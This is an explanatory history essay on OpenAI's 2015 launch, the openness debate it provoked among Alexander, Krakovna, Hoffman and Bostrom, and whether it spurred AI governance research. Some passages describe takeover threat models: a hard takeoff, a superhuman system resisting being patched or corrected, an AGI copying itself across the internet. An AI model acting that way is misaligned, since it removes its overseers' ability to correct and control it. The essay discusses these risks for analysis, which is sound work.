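# OpenAI's 2015 launch, fears of an AI race, and the rise of AI governance research

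## The launch of OpenAI and the people who worried about it

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began as a non-profit research laboratory. Its founders announced it on 11 December 2015 and promised to share its work widely. Some researchers, writers and donors, called here the AI-risk community, thought that very capable AI could cause a global catastrophe. Many of them took the launch as a sign that laboratories were starting to race one another. Over the following years, people in the same circles wrote a good deal about races between AI developers, how much AI research should be public, and how rival developers might cooperate.

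People disagree about whether the launch caused that research. Some say OpenAI set it off. Others say the fear of a race was older than OpenAI and led to both the laboratory and the papers. One can also argue that most of the credit belongs to AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat a champion at the board game Go in March 2016, and to the governments that took an interest in AI soon afterwards.

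### The AI-risk community in 2015

The community was small. In August 2015, four months before the launch, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy published a survey of it, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which named two established institutes, each with a budget of about $1 million a year. They were the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute.

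Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the community its standard argument. AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very fast, a jump known as a hard takeoff, and the resulting system might pursue a goal that its makers had specified badly. In Bostrom's deliberately simple example, an AI that runs a factory is told to make as many paperclips as possible and converts the Earth into paperclips. Open Philanthropy explained that the worry was that a powerful machine would pursue exactly the flawed goal it had been given, not that it would misunderstand what people wanted. The main concern of both institutes was the control problem, which is how to design a system that does what its designers intend.

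Newer organisations had joined them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, had held a conference on AI risk and published an open letter that well-known machine-learning researchers signed. Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, had given FLI $10 million to pass on to researchers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to MIRI, had helped found both FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Much of the arguing took place on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had started, and on allied blogs. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote the most widely read of these blogs.

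The survey warned that governments might use advanced AI for war or social control, and that one country's expectation of another's progress could upset nuclear deterrence. According to the survey, neither MIRI nor FHI had made such questions a major focus. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that these might be among the most serious and least studied risks of all. The survey listed research in law, ethics, economics and policy alongside technical safety work as things a donor could fund. At least one funder had therefore seen this gap in research before OpenAI existed, and later work partly filled it.

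Outside the community these worries had a mixed reception. Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, recalled a quarrel from that spring, in which Bostrom warned a TED conference about containing a superintelligence and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni replied that AI would empower people rather than exterminate them. OpenAI's announcement came during NIPS, the field's largest technical conference, in Montreal. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* reported that the meeting had a symposium on ethical questions, including the survival of the human race. Most of the programme, though, was new mathematics for machine learning, and the magazine's correspondent thought the methods on show were far from matching a toddler's intelligence.

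For those who did worry, Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 was already important. DeepMind was a London start-up whose declared purpose was to build general AI, a goal few companies then stated openly, and the purchase gave it access to Google's money and computers. Bostrom's argument made this matter a great deal, because it held that a developer that reached superintelligence well ahead of everyone else might be able to determine the future alone.

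Google's purchase of DeepMind could raise two different fears. One was that Google would hold too much power, which was a reason to want more developers at the frontier. The other was that competitors would skimp on safety as they hurried to catch up, which was a reason to want fewer developers, or at least slower ones. OpenAI's founders acted on the fear of concentrated power; in private emails in 2015, Altman was already writing about someone other than Google building advanced AI first. Much of the AI-risk community was at least as worried about haste, which helps explain how a laboratory founded by people who took AI risk seriously could alarm others who did too.

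### The announcement

*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the founding statement in full on FLI's website the day it came out. Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and "the OpenAI team" wrote the statement, which describes a non-profit research company whose goal is to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, free of any need to make money. Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher from Google, was research director. Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Musk and Sam Altman, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, were co-chairs.

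The text is cautious about the technology, calling the AI of 2015 impressive but narrow. It says that researchers will keep removing AI's limits and that "in the extreme case" AI will match people at virtually every intellectual task, but it gives no date. It argues for a new laboratory on the grounds that, when human-level AI comes within reach, there should be a leading institution that can put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Musk was blunter with the press. According to a launch-day news report excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial-Intelligence Research Center Is Founded* (2015), he named the long-range goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.

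The project had nine donors: Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, the investor Peter Thiel, and three organisations, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology firm Infosys, and Y Combinator's research arm. According to the statement, they had committed $1 billion in total. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that Musk had privately pressed for that figure instead of $100 million. Headlines gave the sum without much qualification, and Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, described technology giants banding together to invest it. But the sum was a pledge over an indefinite period, not a budget. The founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years, and Lashinsky wrote of "up to" $1 billion. Even so, one per cent of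 it would have paid for MIRI and FHI together for five years. Lashinsky also repeated Higginbotham's complaint that the list of backers was full of technology celebrities and included no policymakers or consumer advocates.

OpenAI promised less sharing in its launch statement than its name suggested. It would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, which left room for exceptions. It would also share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions, but the statement did not mention releasing data or trained models. Sharing was not unusual at the time. Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) reported the launch alongside two other recent announcements: Google had released its machine-learning software TensorFlow for anyone to use, and Facebook was doing the same with the design of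 an AI server.

### "As possible" or "as is possible safely"

Copies of the founding statement differ in one phrase. According to the version on OpenAI (2015), the company's own web page for the announcement, AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The copy that Conn posted on launch day has "as is possible safely" instead of "as possible".

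The longer wording is the original. It appears in Durusau's blog post *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), which is time-stamped 11:55 on the night of the launch. It also appears in AFP's next-day report, *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015), in the BBC's *Tech giants pledge $1bn for 'altruistic AI' venture, OpenAI*, and in the passage that MIT Technology Review copied from OpenAI's site. Separate copyists are unlikely to have all added the same awkward adverb. OpenAI's page also gives a different Twitter address from the one in the launch-day copies, which is another sign that somebody edited the page after publication.

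It is harder to say when "safely" was removed. The Kurzweil Library item, dated 11 December, has the shorter wording, "as possible", but its quotation combines separate paragraphs, and whoever combined them may have trimmed the end. Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?*, published on Slate Star Codex on 17 December 2015, also has "as possible", again in a quotation with a cut in the middle. If Alexander copied the wording exactly, the change came by 17 December. If not, it could have come at any time since.

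The word "safely" matters because the statement contains little else about safety. OpenAI conceded that AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", but apart from that, "safely" is the only word that limits how far it meant to spread AI. The shorter text leaves the word out, so its readers saw the promise without the condition. Alexander's essay, which became the best-known criticism of the launch, quoted the shorter text.

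By June 2016 the wording had changed again. OpenAI (2016) gave the mission as building safe AI and distributing AI's benefits as widely and evenly as possible, and Fortune (2026) found the same wording in the organisation's tax filings for 2016 and 2017. This version mentioned safety again, but it changed what was to be distributed to AI's benefits, which a laboratory can share without sharing the AI itself.

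### The reasons Musk and Altman gave

Musk and Altman gave their fullest public defence of the plan in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, published on Medium at the time of the launch. Slate Star Codex quotes the central exchanges. Musk said that some people want many AIs and others want a small number, and that the founders "think probably many is good." He said it was also good to tie AI to the wills of individual people. In a passage that the Kurzweil Library reproduced, he said the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, because then no person or small group could have AI "superpower".

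Asked in an interview whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected that it would, and that it would be open source and usable by everyone "instead of useable by, say, just Google". He said others could repurpose the work without sharing the results, but OpenAI would make everything it developed itself available to all. This promise went well beyond the founding statement, which encouraged publication but, in its original wording, limited distribution to what was safe. Altman named no such exception, so people who formed their view of OpenAI from the interview were reacting to the stronger promise.

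Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering a Dr. Evil who used its AI. Musk called the question excellent and said the founders had debated it quite a bit. Altman replied that society copes with villains because most people are good and can act together to contain the rest, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. The alternative, he said, was a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else". If that AI went wrong, or Dr. Evil got hold of it, nothing could oppose it.

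The argument works only if four things are true. The AIs must be roughly equal in strength, or the villain's may win before the others can respond. Most of their owners must mean well. Defence must not be much harder than attack, as it is with some weapons. And the AIs must obey their owners, since machines that nobody controls will not police one another on humanity's behalf. Altman argued only that most people mean well. The AIs would not be equally strong if there were a hard takeoff, and they would not obey their owners if nobody had solved the control problem. The AI-risk community had spent a decade thinking about these two possibilities, and critics from that community raised these objections within the week.

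Still, the interview shows that Musk and Altman had a theory of safety. They believed that the main danger lay in how power was distributed and that wide access was the remedy.

### Race, openness and governance research

Participants in the debate that followed used a few words loosely. Here, an *AI race* means a contest to build advanced AI first in which each developer is tempted to give up safety for speed. Rivalry alone is not enough, since two laboratories may bid for the same researchers or publish competing results every month without either shortening a safety test. A race also requires that coming first brings a large reward and that taking care slows development.

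*Openness* means promptly releasing code, scientific findings, data or model weights (the numbers a system learns in training, which are needed to run it) to the public. It can also cover less tangible things, such as safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, counts openness about each of these as a separate form, alongside openness about source code, science and data. The distinction is useful because a laboratory can practise one form without the others. It might publish all its safety methods but none of its code, which would teach rivals to be more careful without helping them catch up.

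*AI governance research* is the study of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use advanced AI. Unlike technical safety research, which is about how to make a machine follow its designers' intentions, it includes questions such as whether two companies could trust each other to delay releasing their systems until they had tested them for safety.

### Four tests of causation

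A paper on AI races dated 2016 does not establish that OpenAI's launch caused this research. Four tests can help determine whether it did, though some are stronger than others.

The launch cannot have caused anything written before it, unless the author knew about it in advance. Dates can therefore rule out a claim that the launch influenced a work, but they cannot prove one. They also need careful handling, because academic papers circulate long before journals print them. Bostrom's paper on openness has a journal date of 2017, but Krakovna (2016) was already discussing it in *Clopen AI* in August 2016. The relevant date is when the author began work, which is often the hardest to find.

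If OpenAI prompted a paper, the paper would probably mention it. A mention is stronger evidence of this when OpenAI is the problem the paper sets out to analyse than when it is one example in a list that would read much the same without it. Lists by other people are weaker evidence still. Krakovna opened a survey of that year's debate on openness with the OpenAI announcement, followed by Alexander's essay and Bostrom's paper. This is good evidence that contemporaries saw a single conversation, but it doesn't show why Bostrom joined it.

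Authors' own accounts of what moved them are the most direct evidence of their motives, and can reveal a motive that left no trace in the footnotes. But such testimony is subject to the usual errors of memory. OpenAI became one of the most famous companies in the world, so someone looking back from the 2020s may give its founding a larger part than it had. A remark from 2016 is therefore better evidence than a recollection from ten years later.

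Most cases depend on whether the work would probably have been written anyway, which no document can settle outright. The evidence is indirect and consists of research plans and grants from before December 2015, work on the same subject by people who paid OpenAI no attention, and other events that could have had the same effect. The answer may also differ for different features of the same work. An event can bring a paper forward by a year, or supply its subject, even when the author would have written something anyway. In August 2015, Open Philanthropy had policy research on its list of things to fund, so some of that research would very likely have found money without OpenAI. It is much less clear that anyone would have chosen to study openness.

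## The view that OpenAI's launch set off the research

Those who credit OpenAI with setting off the research can point to how the AI-risk community's situation changed in December 2015. Until then, DeepMind had no rich rival that openly aimed at general AI, so it had no one to race against. OpenAI became that rival, and its founders wanted to give powerful AI to everyone. Bostrom and others had already described what competition might do to safety, but as a problem for the future. On this view, the launch made the problem current, and it made openness, which had been an academic habit, a policy on which human survival might depend.

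If that is right, arguments about races and openness that focused on OpenAI should have started soon after the launch. They did, first on LessWrong and then on Alexander's blog.

### The first reactions on LessWrong

OpenAI seemed to be planning a great deal of deep-learning research and meant to give the results away. In an early objection on the forum, one member doubted that this would speed up "Friendly AI", the forum's term for AI that reliably shares human values, relative to AI as a whole. If both sped up equally, safety work would be no further along when dangerous systems arrived, and everyone would have fewer years to prepare. The member added that the founders didn't seem to know what they were doing, then, after a complaint about tone, reworded this to say that their strategy might be counterproductive.

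Others were harsher. One compared the plan to handing out nuclear reactors along with instructions for making a bomb. Another answered Altman's claim that many good AIs would restrain a bad one by arguing that defence often takes far more resources than attack, since a bomber can pick the building with the fewest guards.

Some people defended the founders. One member thought they were trying hard to avoid an arms race, and that avoiding one might justify somewhat faster AI progress in the short run. The same member suspected that AI research was short of talented people rather than money, in which case another rich laboratory would not speed it up much. Someone else pointed out that anyone who doubted a hard takeoff should probably prefer many slightly superhuman AIs to a single one. The founders' emphasis on openness also had a possible political explanation, since a project of this size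 with such prominent backers would otherwise look like a bid for power.

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, said that OpenAI and his institute would collaborate to some extent, which reassured several people. Some had expected Altman to give MIRI money and were puzzled that he had started his own laboratory. People also disagreed about whether MIRI now needed donations less, because OpenAI might do the same work, or more urgently, because OpenAI might speed up AI without much thought for safety. One member had already raised a quarterly donation to MIRI by five per cent of income.

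That donation is a small but clear example of the launch leading to research funding. But the money went to an institute that worked mainly on the control problem, and nobody in the discussion proposed funding a study of races or openness.

### Alexander's argument

Alexander's essay of 17 December 2015 organised these scattered objections. It opens with a fable about inventors who try to prevent a monopoly on a weapon and end up giving everyone the means to cause an accident. In the 1920s, a group of rich and clever people worry that the first nation to build an atomic bomb will rule the world. They start their own bomb project and learn that the weapon needs uranium, which one country could monopolise. So they invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anybody can build from the parts of a Ford Model T, but a small mistake in assembly will destroy half the planet. They post the instructions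 to every household, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

Alexander thought the Dr. Evil whom Levy had raised in his interview was the wrong villain. A Dr. Evil who could make a superintelligence do what he wanted would already have solved the control problem, and Alexander would have counted that as a victory. He replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. Because testing takes years, Dr. Amoral wins any fair race.

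Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that the hope had always been for an unfair race, in which the best researchers would see what was at stake and join Dr. Good, giving his team enough of a lead to delay for testing. Publication destroys that lead. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Dr. Good discovers how to build a superintelligence three years before Dr. Amoral would have, and needs two years for testing. If he keeps the discovery secret, he finishes testing with a year to spare. If he publishes it, Dr. Amoral can run the design the same week. Alexander therefore argued that publication lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace, because anyone can run the latest design at full power and that person will do so first.

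Altman had relied on most people being good, but Alexander's argument holds even if nearly everyone is, because a single careless developer is enough to cause harm. Dr. Amoral doesn't need to be malicious or especially skilled, since Dr. Good has already done the difficult part.

The argument needs two further premises, and Alexander was open about both. One is a hard takeoff, which he illustrated with an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He offered evolution as a reason to expect this. It took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He also thought that people differ from chimpanzees largely in brain size, with no brilliant new mechanism. Once researchers had a few basic principles, they might therefore reach and then pass human intelligence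 by simulating more neurons. In that case, giving everybody an AI would achieve little, because there would be hardly any time between the first useful system and the point at which nobody controlled the systems.

These are analogies, and they leave out the time and money it takes to build computers. *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, finds that events have so far fit the view of the researcher Paul Christiano, who expected a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky first predicted. That weakens Alexander's case as a forecast, but the essay could still have moved people in 2015, when many of its readers found a hard takeoff plausible.

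His other premise was that AI is difficult to control. Google Maps has a simple job and millions of people test it daily, he wrote, yet it still sometimes directs a driver over a cliff. Google then patches it. A system more capable than its makers might resist being patched, as people would resist aliens who arrived to correct a supposed error in human nature. Testing a weak version would help only to a point, since a superhuman system has many more ways to cause trouble. Developers would need to work on the weak version long and carefully before letting it grow, and they could not do that if someone else had already downloaded it.

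Alexander compared two extreme cases. If takeoff is slow and control is easy, openness does good, because it stops anyone from gaining too much power by being the only one with AI. If takeoff is fast and control is difficult, openness may kill everyone. He also touched on a mixed case, in which takeoff is fast but the machines stay obedient. Dr. Evil is a real danger in that case, and publishing would give him the technology. Alexander didn't work through the remaining combination, a slow takeoff with difficult control, in which there would be time to notice mistakes but careless people could keep making them.

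Alexander then asked what harm from concentrated AI could justify the risk. He argued that Apple and Google had overtaken Microsoft after it seemed certain to dominate the internet, that governments break up companies that grow too strong, and that the poor would probably get AI too, since software costs almost nothing to copy. He thought even a world run by Google would be a minor harm compared with human extinction. This is the weakest part of the essay, because although extinction is worse than a monopoly, the choice also depends on how likely each is, and he gave no estimate for either. OpenAI's founders could have accepted everything he wrote about Dr. Amoral and still thought an AI-backed dictatorship much more likely than extinction.

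The end of the essay matters most for the question of cause. Alexander was puzzled that people who had read Bostrom would do this. Conversations with some people in the field gave him the impression of "a competition that was heating up". Teams were moving "more quickly and determinedly than anyone expected", and he could not see how a careful developer could keep up with them. So OpenAI looked to him like an act of desperation, a gamble by Dr. Good to get ahead and make room for at least some safety research.

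Alexander, the best-known critic of the launch, took OpenAI as a sign that a race was already on, not as the start of one, and said there had "always" been a lurking fear of a race. He named neither the people he had talked to nor the teams, so this is second-hand evidence about the state of the field. It is good evidence about Alexander himself, though. The launch led him to write, even though he placed the underlying cause earlier.

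### The exchange of 2 January 2016

Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay drew nearly 800 comments, and FLI posted it on its own website. Sixteen days after the essay appeared, someone emailed Musk about OpenAI, having seen him, Altman and others praise open-source AI in interviews. The sender warned that openness was no "panacea" for safety and that their approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to the essay for an explanation of the more obvious reasons, said there were other important ones, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

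For years the public could not tell who had written this email. OpenAI released part of the exchange in the blog post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), during its legal dispute with Musk, to support its claim that he had known the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. The sender's name is blacked out in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, but it came out in the 2026 trial. The court document reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) names Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hayden Field of The Verge also identified Hassabis from the court papers, in a May 2026 report that Digitpatrox reposted.

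Hassabis ran the laboratory that OpenAI had been founded to rival, and he had commercial reasons to dislike a competitor that promised to give its work away. But he described the same danger as Alexander, and his email shows that the heads of both laboratories had encountered the argument within little more than three weeks of the launch.

Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders six minutes after it was sent, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He fairly summarised Alexander's argument that if there is a hard takeoff, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe one. Alexander had said little about the hardware. If only the owners of enormous computers can run the published design, the most careless member of a small group sets the pace, and governments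 could conceivably monitor that group.

Sutskever did not dispute the argument, and wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed five minutes later, replying "Yup".

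Alexander's essay probably did not change OpenAI's policy, because the founders already had reservations about openness before the launch. In June 2015 Altman told Musk by email that they would keep discussing which work to open-source and which to hold back. On 20 November he proposed bylaws under which the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The founders kept these reservations after the launch. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to a fact-checker from Wired, saying that giving research away was best in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The founders had not stated their reservations clearly in public, so their critics were attacking a more open policy than the founders privately intended. The debate about openness might have been much quieter if Altman had described the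 proposed bylaw to Levy.

### From a quarrel to a set of questions

By the summer of 2016, some people were asking which parts of AI research should be public, rather than whether all of it should be. Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, did so in her August overview. She noted that people in the AI safety community disagreed with one another as well as with outsiders, and she thought complete openness and complete secrecy were both bad.

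She divided information about AI into technical information, such as papers, data and source code, and strategic information, such as a laboratory's goals, its forecasts and the membership of its ethics board. Following Bostrom's paper, she thought openness about strategy was generally helpful, while openness about technical work was good at first but risky later, because it could intensify a race. She considered papers and data less dangerous than code, since rebuilding a neural network from even a good paper usually takes a lot of trial and error over its settings. In her view, releasing all the code for an AGI would be extremely unsafe, because anybody with enough computing power could run it and the AGI might copy itself across the internet.

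Her most original suggestion was to publish the code that defines a system's goal but withhold the code that works out how to achieve it. The public could then check whether the goal was acceptable without being able to build the system. This assumes that a system's goals are written in separate, readable code. Today's large language models get their goals largely from training, so the same release would reveal much less. Krakovna also saw that outsiders would struggle to verify how much a company was sharing, and that nobody could easily enforce a rule on sharing. She therefore recommended that the leading companies jointly draw up short-term and long-term guidelines.

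This short essay comes closer to AI governance research than anything else that critics of the launch wrote in the year after it. It breaks one question into several that can be answered separately and discusses verification and enforcement.

The argument had become more forceful by the following spring, when Ben Hoffman (2017) published *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on LessWrong. He first considered the possibility that OpenAI and DeepMind were doing work that led towards superintelligence. In that case, he argued, DeepMind could have stopped to check a dangerous system while it was well ahead. With a credible rival close behind, it might skip some checks for fear that the rival would release something unsafe first. The rival would notice and hurry too, since each team trusted itself more than the other. By sharing its results, OpenAI would also bring in more competitors, some of whom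 might care less about safety.

Hoffman thought it more likely, however, that neither laboratory was working on anything very relevant to superintelligence. In that case, publishing would do no harm and might do a lot of good, but OpenAI would draw money, talent and attention away from groups such as MIRI and FHI. As an example, he cited Open Philanthropy's largest grant ever, which it had just made to OpenAI in return for a board seat for its director, Holden Karnofsky. The grant was bigger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, FHI, FLI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI combined. Hoffman conceded that OpenAI employed serious safety researchers, including Christiano and Amodei, but he could not see how their work fitted with the rest of the organisation.

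Hoffman also reported that, in many conversations within the AI-risk community, he had found nobody who would defend OpenAI's original conception as their own opinion. That may reflect his friends' views more than the community's, since several LessWrong members had defended parts of the plan in December 2015. His claim about DeepMind is also open to question. A laboratory without close rivals can be careful, but it may still hurry because its owner wants products. Someone who had worked at a machine-learning start-up commented that colleagues there took superintelligence seriously as a distant problem but could not see how their own models, which struggled with fairly simple language tasks, would ever become superintelligent.

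### Later recollections of lost cooperation

The most dramatic statements about the launch came years later. In October 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that it had ruined humanity's chances of survival by destroying a "nascent spirit of cooperation", and that nothing else its founders had done in their lives mattered by comparison. In 2025 Markowitz reported in *Will AI save us or destroy us?* that Yudkowsky had realised on the day of the launch that humanity probably would not survive. A reader commenting on *What just happened?* recalled Yudkowsky saying in an interview, "I did my crying in 2015", and presumed that OpenAI was the reason.

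Alexander had become blunter too. In 2023 he wrote on Astral Codex Ten, his later blog, that the great aim of the early 2010s had been to avoid a race. DeepMind would go slowly and get things right, but then Musk founded OpenAI and "murdered that plan". One reader objected, "Everyone being who?", and pointed out that neither the big technology companies nor the universities had been trying to avoid a race. That reader quoted Alexander as saying what "everyone" wanted, while another quoted the same passage as referring to "all the alignment people". Alexander had probably narrowed the claim, and the narrower version is much easier to believe.

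Alexander's 2023 account also differs from what he wrote in 2015. He then described OpenAI as a desperate response to a competition already under way, but by 2023 he was describing it as what had ended a workable plan. In the years between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and become DeepMind's chief rival. People who know how events turned out tend to place the turning point early, so the 2015 essay is the better guide to what Alexander believed at the time.

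Participants in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* (2021), a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's tweets, questioned his claim almost at once. One asked what cooperation he meant, and another doubted that there would have been much of it over the previous six years even without OpenAI. A third tried to list the damage, saying that OpenAI had spread the belief that everyone should have access to AI research, created a second leading laboratory, and shown other companies through its publications how well large language models worked. But this participant thought that more laboratories would probably have appeared anyway and that OpenAI had mainly made things happen sooner.

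Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has placed the breakdown even earlier. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a countervailing force to Google*, he recalled that Hassabis had meant to build AGI safely with Google's resources, and that the plan collapsed because Musk, Altman and Sutskever feared he would become a dictator. If so, trust was lost before OpenAI existed, and the founding of OpenAI was one of the results. None of these people pointed to an agreement, joint project or regular meeting that the launch ended. They may be right that the mood changed, but it is hard to establish from memory when that happened.

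### Why criticism is not yet a research programme

The launch plainly set off an argument, and few claims about this period are better supported. The essays appeared soon afterward and were about OpenAI, and the essayists said why they were writing.

A body of research requires more than this, including questions that several people can work on, a method for answering them, and funding for their time. Alexander, a psychiatrist with a blog, ended his essay hoping that OpenAI's leaders knew what they were doing. Hoffman wanted to understand why well-meant donations had gone wrong. Neither proposed a study of how rival laboratories behave, and Krakovna addressed her call for joint guidelines to companies.

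The criticism did not multiply either. According to *What just happened?*, the AI safety community had very few discussions of this kind about the AGI companies before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It attributes this to reluctance to criticise powerful people, and the author admits to having voted down a critical post for fear of alienating OpenAI. Research on races and coordination grew during those years, so something other than public anger at OpenAI must have sustained it.

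Bostrom's paper on openness was the only academic research among the pieces Krakovna listed in August 2016 as the year's debate. Whether the launch produced research as well as argument in that first year therefore depends largely on why Bostrom wrote the paper.

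## Bostrom's 2016 analysis of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom examined whether AI would turn out better or worse in the long run if developers shared more of their work. FHI issued it as a technical report in 2016. It was circulating by 4 May, less than five months after OpenAI's launch, when O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) recommended it. The journal *Global Policy* accepted the paper that November and published it in February 2017 with few changes.

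### Ties to the launch

Bostrom mentions OpenAI twice. Near the beginning he lists companies that publish much of their AI research, and adds that the "recently announced OpenAI initiative" has made openness part of its brand. Later he quotes Musk's remark to Levy about giving AI powers to everyone, as one of the project's stated motives. He says he wrote the paper because people had recently become interested in openness in AI and, as far as he knew, no academic work had addressed it directly.

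Bostrom doesn't say whose interest he meant. Google and Facebook were also giving away AI software at the time, but OpenAI is the only developer whose case for openness he quotes, so its launch is the most likely reason he took up the subject when he did. His method came from earlier work. His 2014 book was about the control problem, and on competition he cited a mathematical model of an AI race that FHI had published in 2013.

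Bostrom's claim to be first is not quite right. Hibbard's 2008 conference paper, *Open Source AI*, had already argued that the designers of superhuman AI act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not, and that only an open design would keep them honest. Hibbard admitted that malicious or incompetent people might use such a design. He answered that competent, well-meaning people should build AI faster, and that "good guy" AIs should then restrain the "bad guy" ones. Altman gave Levy much the same answer in 2015.

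Goertzel and Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) has a section on whether open or closed development is safer. Goertzel and Pitt were building an open-source AGI system and preferred openness, partly because they distrusted self-appointed elites and partly because a secret project can be seized from outside or betrayed from within. They also observed that terrorists had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in print. But they said they would not try to argue the case rigorously, and neither they nor Hibbard examined how sharing would change the behaviour of rival laboratories, as Bostrom later did.

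Bostrom thanked DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for comments and discussion. He also thanked Christiano, but none of OpenAI's founders. Hassabis had warned Musk about openness in January, and DeepMind was ahead of its rivals, so a paper that found value in a front-runner's lead suited its interests. This is a reason to read the argument carefully, but it is weak evidence that DeepMind influenced Bostrom, since he had worried about close races before OpenAI existed and the acknowledgements don't show what anyone said to him.

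### What counts as openness

By default, Bostrom uses "openness" to mean putting all relevant source code into the public domain, continuously and as soon as feasible, and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He considers other forms of openness separately because they have different effects.

Bostrom describes most leading developers as highly open. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented their latest work at conferences and released some code. A laboratory could go further by installing always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow its meetings and even join in. The practical question was therefore what a little more openness would do. Alexander had mostly written about a more dramatic case, in which somebody publishes a working design for a superintelligence.

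### Benefits in the near term

Bostrom thought that in the short run, releasing code would spread existing techniques to more people at very little cost. He expected the benefit to be small because so much was already public.

Over a period long enough for new research, sharing can also weaken the incentive to do it. A firm earns less from an idea that its competitors can copy, and economists since Joseph Schumpeter have argued that society must accept some monopoly profit to get innovation. Bostrom lists several reasons why firms might still invest. Their researchers need to do original work to understand what others are doing. Copying takes time, so the inventor gets a head start. The inventor may own something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a mining company finds a way to reach ore in its own ground. Talented young researchers want to publish to build their reputations, so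 a laboratory that wants to hire them has a selfish reason to be open. Sutskever had privately given Musk the same reason for openness.

A rule that forced every developer to share might therefore slow progress or speed it up. Bostrom was more confident about the effect of a single laboratory choosing to share more than was commercially sensible, "perhaps for altruistic reasons", a description that fits how OpenAI presented itself. This would not reduce other firms' rewards in the same way, and would plausibly speed up AI, at least if the laboratory worked on basic research. He was still not certain, and cited a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some conditions, philanthropic research displaces so much commercial research that growth falls.

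Bostrom expected faster progress to do more good than harm in the short and medium term. Self-driving vehicles, for example, might eventually prevent most of the world's 1.2 million annual road deaths. He acknowledged the dangers of autonomous weapons, surveillance, cyber attacks and failures in complex systems, but thought one could imagine benefits in each area that were at least as plausible. Automated weapons might kill fewer civilians, for instance, and surveillance might reduce crime. This argument is weak because a benefit that is as easy to imagine as a harm may still be smaller. He said his optimism rested largely on extrapolating from past technology and economic growth.

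### Faster progress

For the long term, Bostrom judged openness by its effect on the control problem and on what he called the political problem, meaning how to ensure that the people or institutions with power over advanced AI use it for the common good. He thought openness could affect both by speeding up AI development, making the race closer, or involving more outsiders.

Whether faster AI development is good depends partly on whose interests count. Almost one per cent of the world's population dies each year, so somebody who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want superintelligence soon if it could greatly reduce the death rate. Somebody who gives equal weight to all future generations has much less reason to hurry, because a few years' delay matters little compared with an increase in the risk that humanity has no future.

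Faster progress would also leave less time for safety research, as one LessWrong member had objected when OpenAI launched. Bostrom added that safety would probably fall behind, because safety researchers already shared most of their work and would gain less than others from a general move towards openness. But an earlier superintelligence might arrive in time to prevent some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

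Bostrom gave all of this little weight, because he doubted that slightly more openness would change the arrival date very much.

### Why a closer race makes it hard to pause

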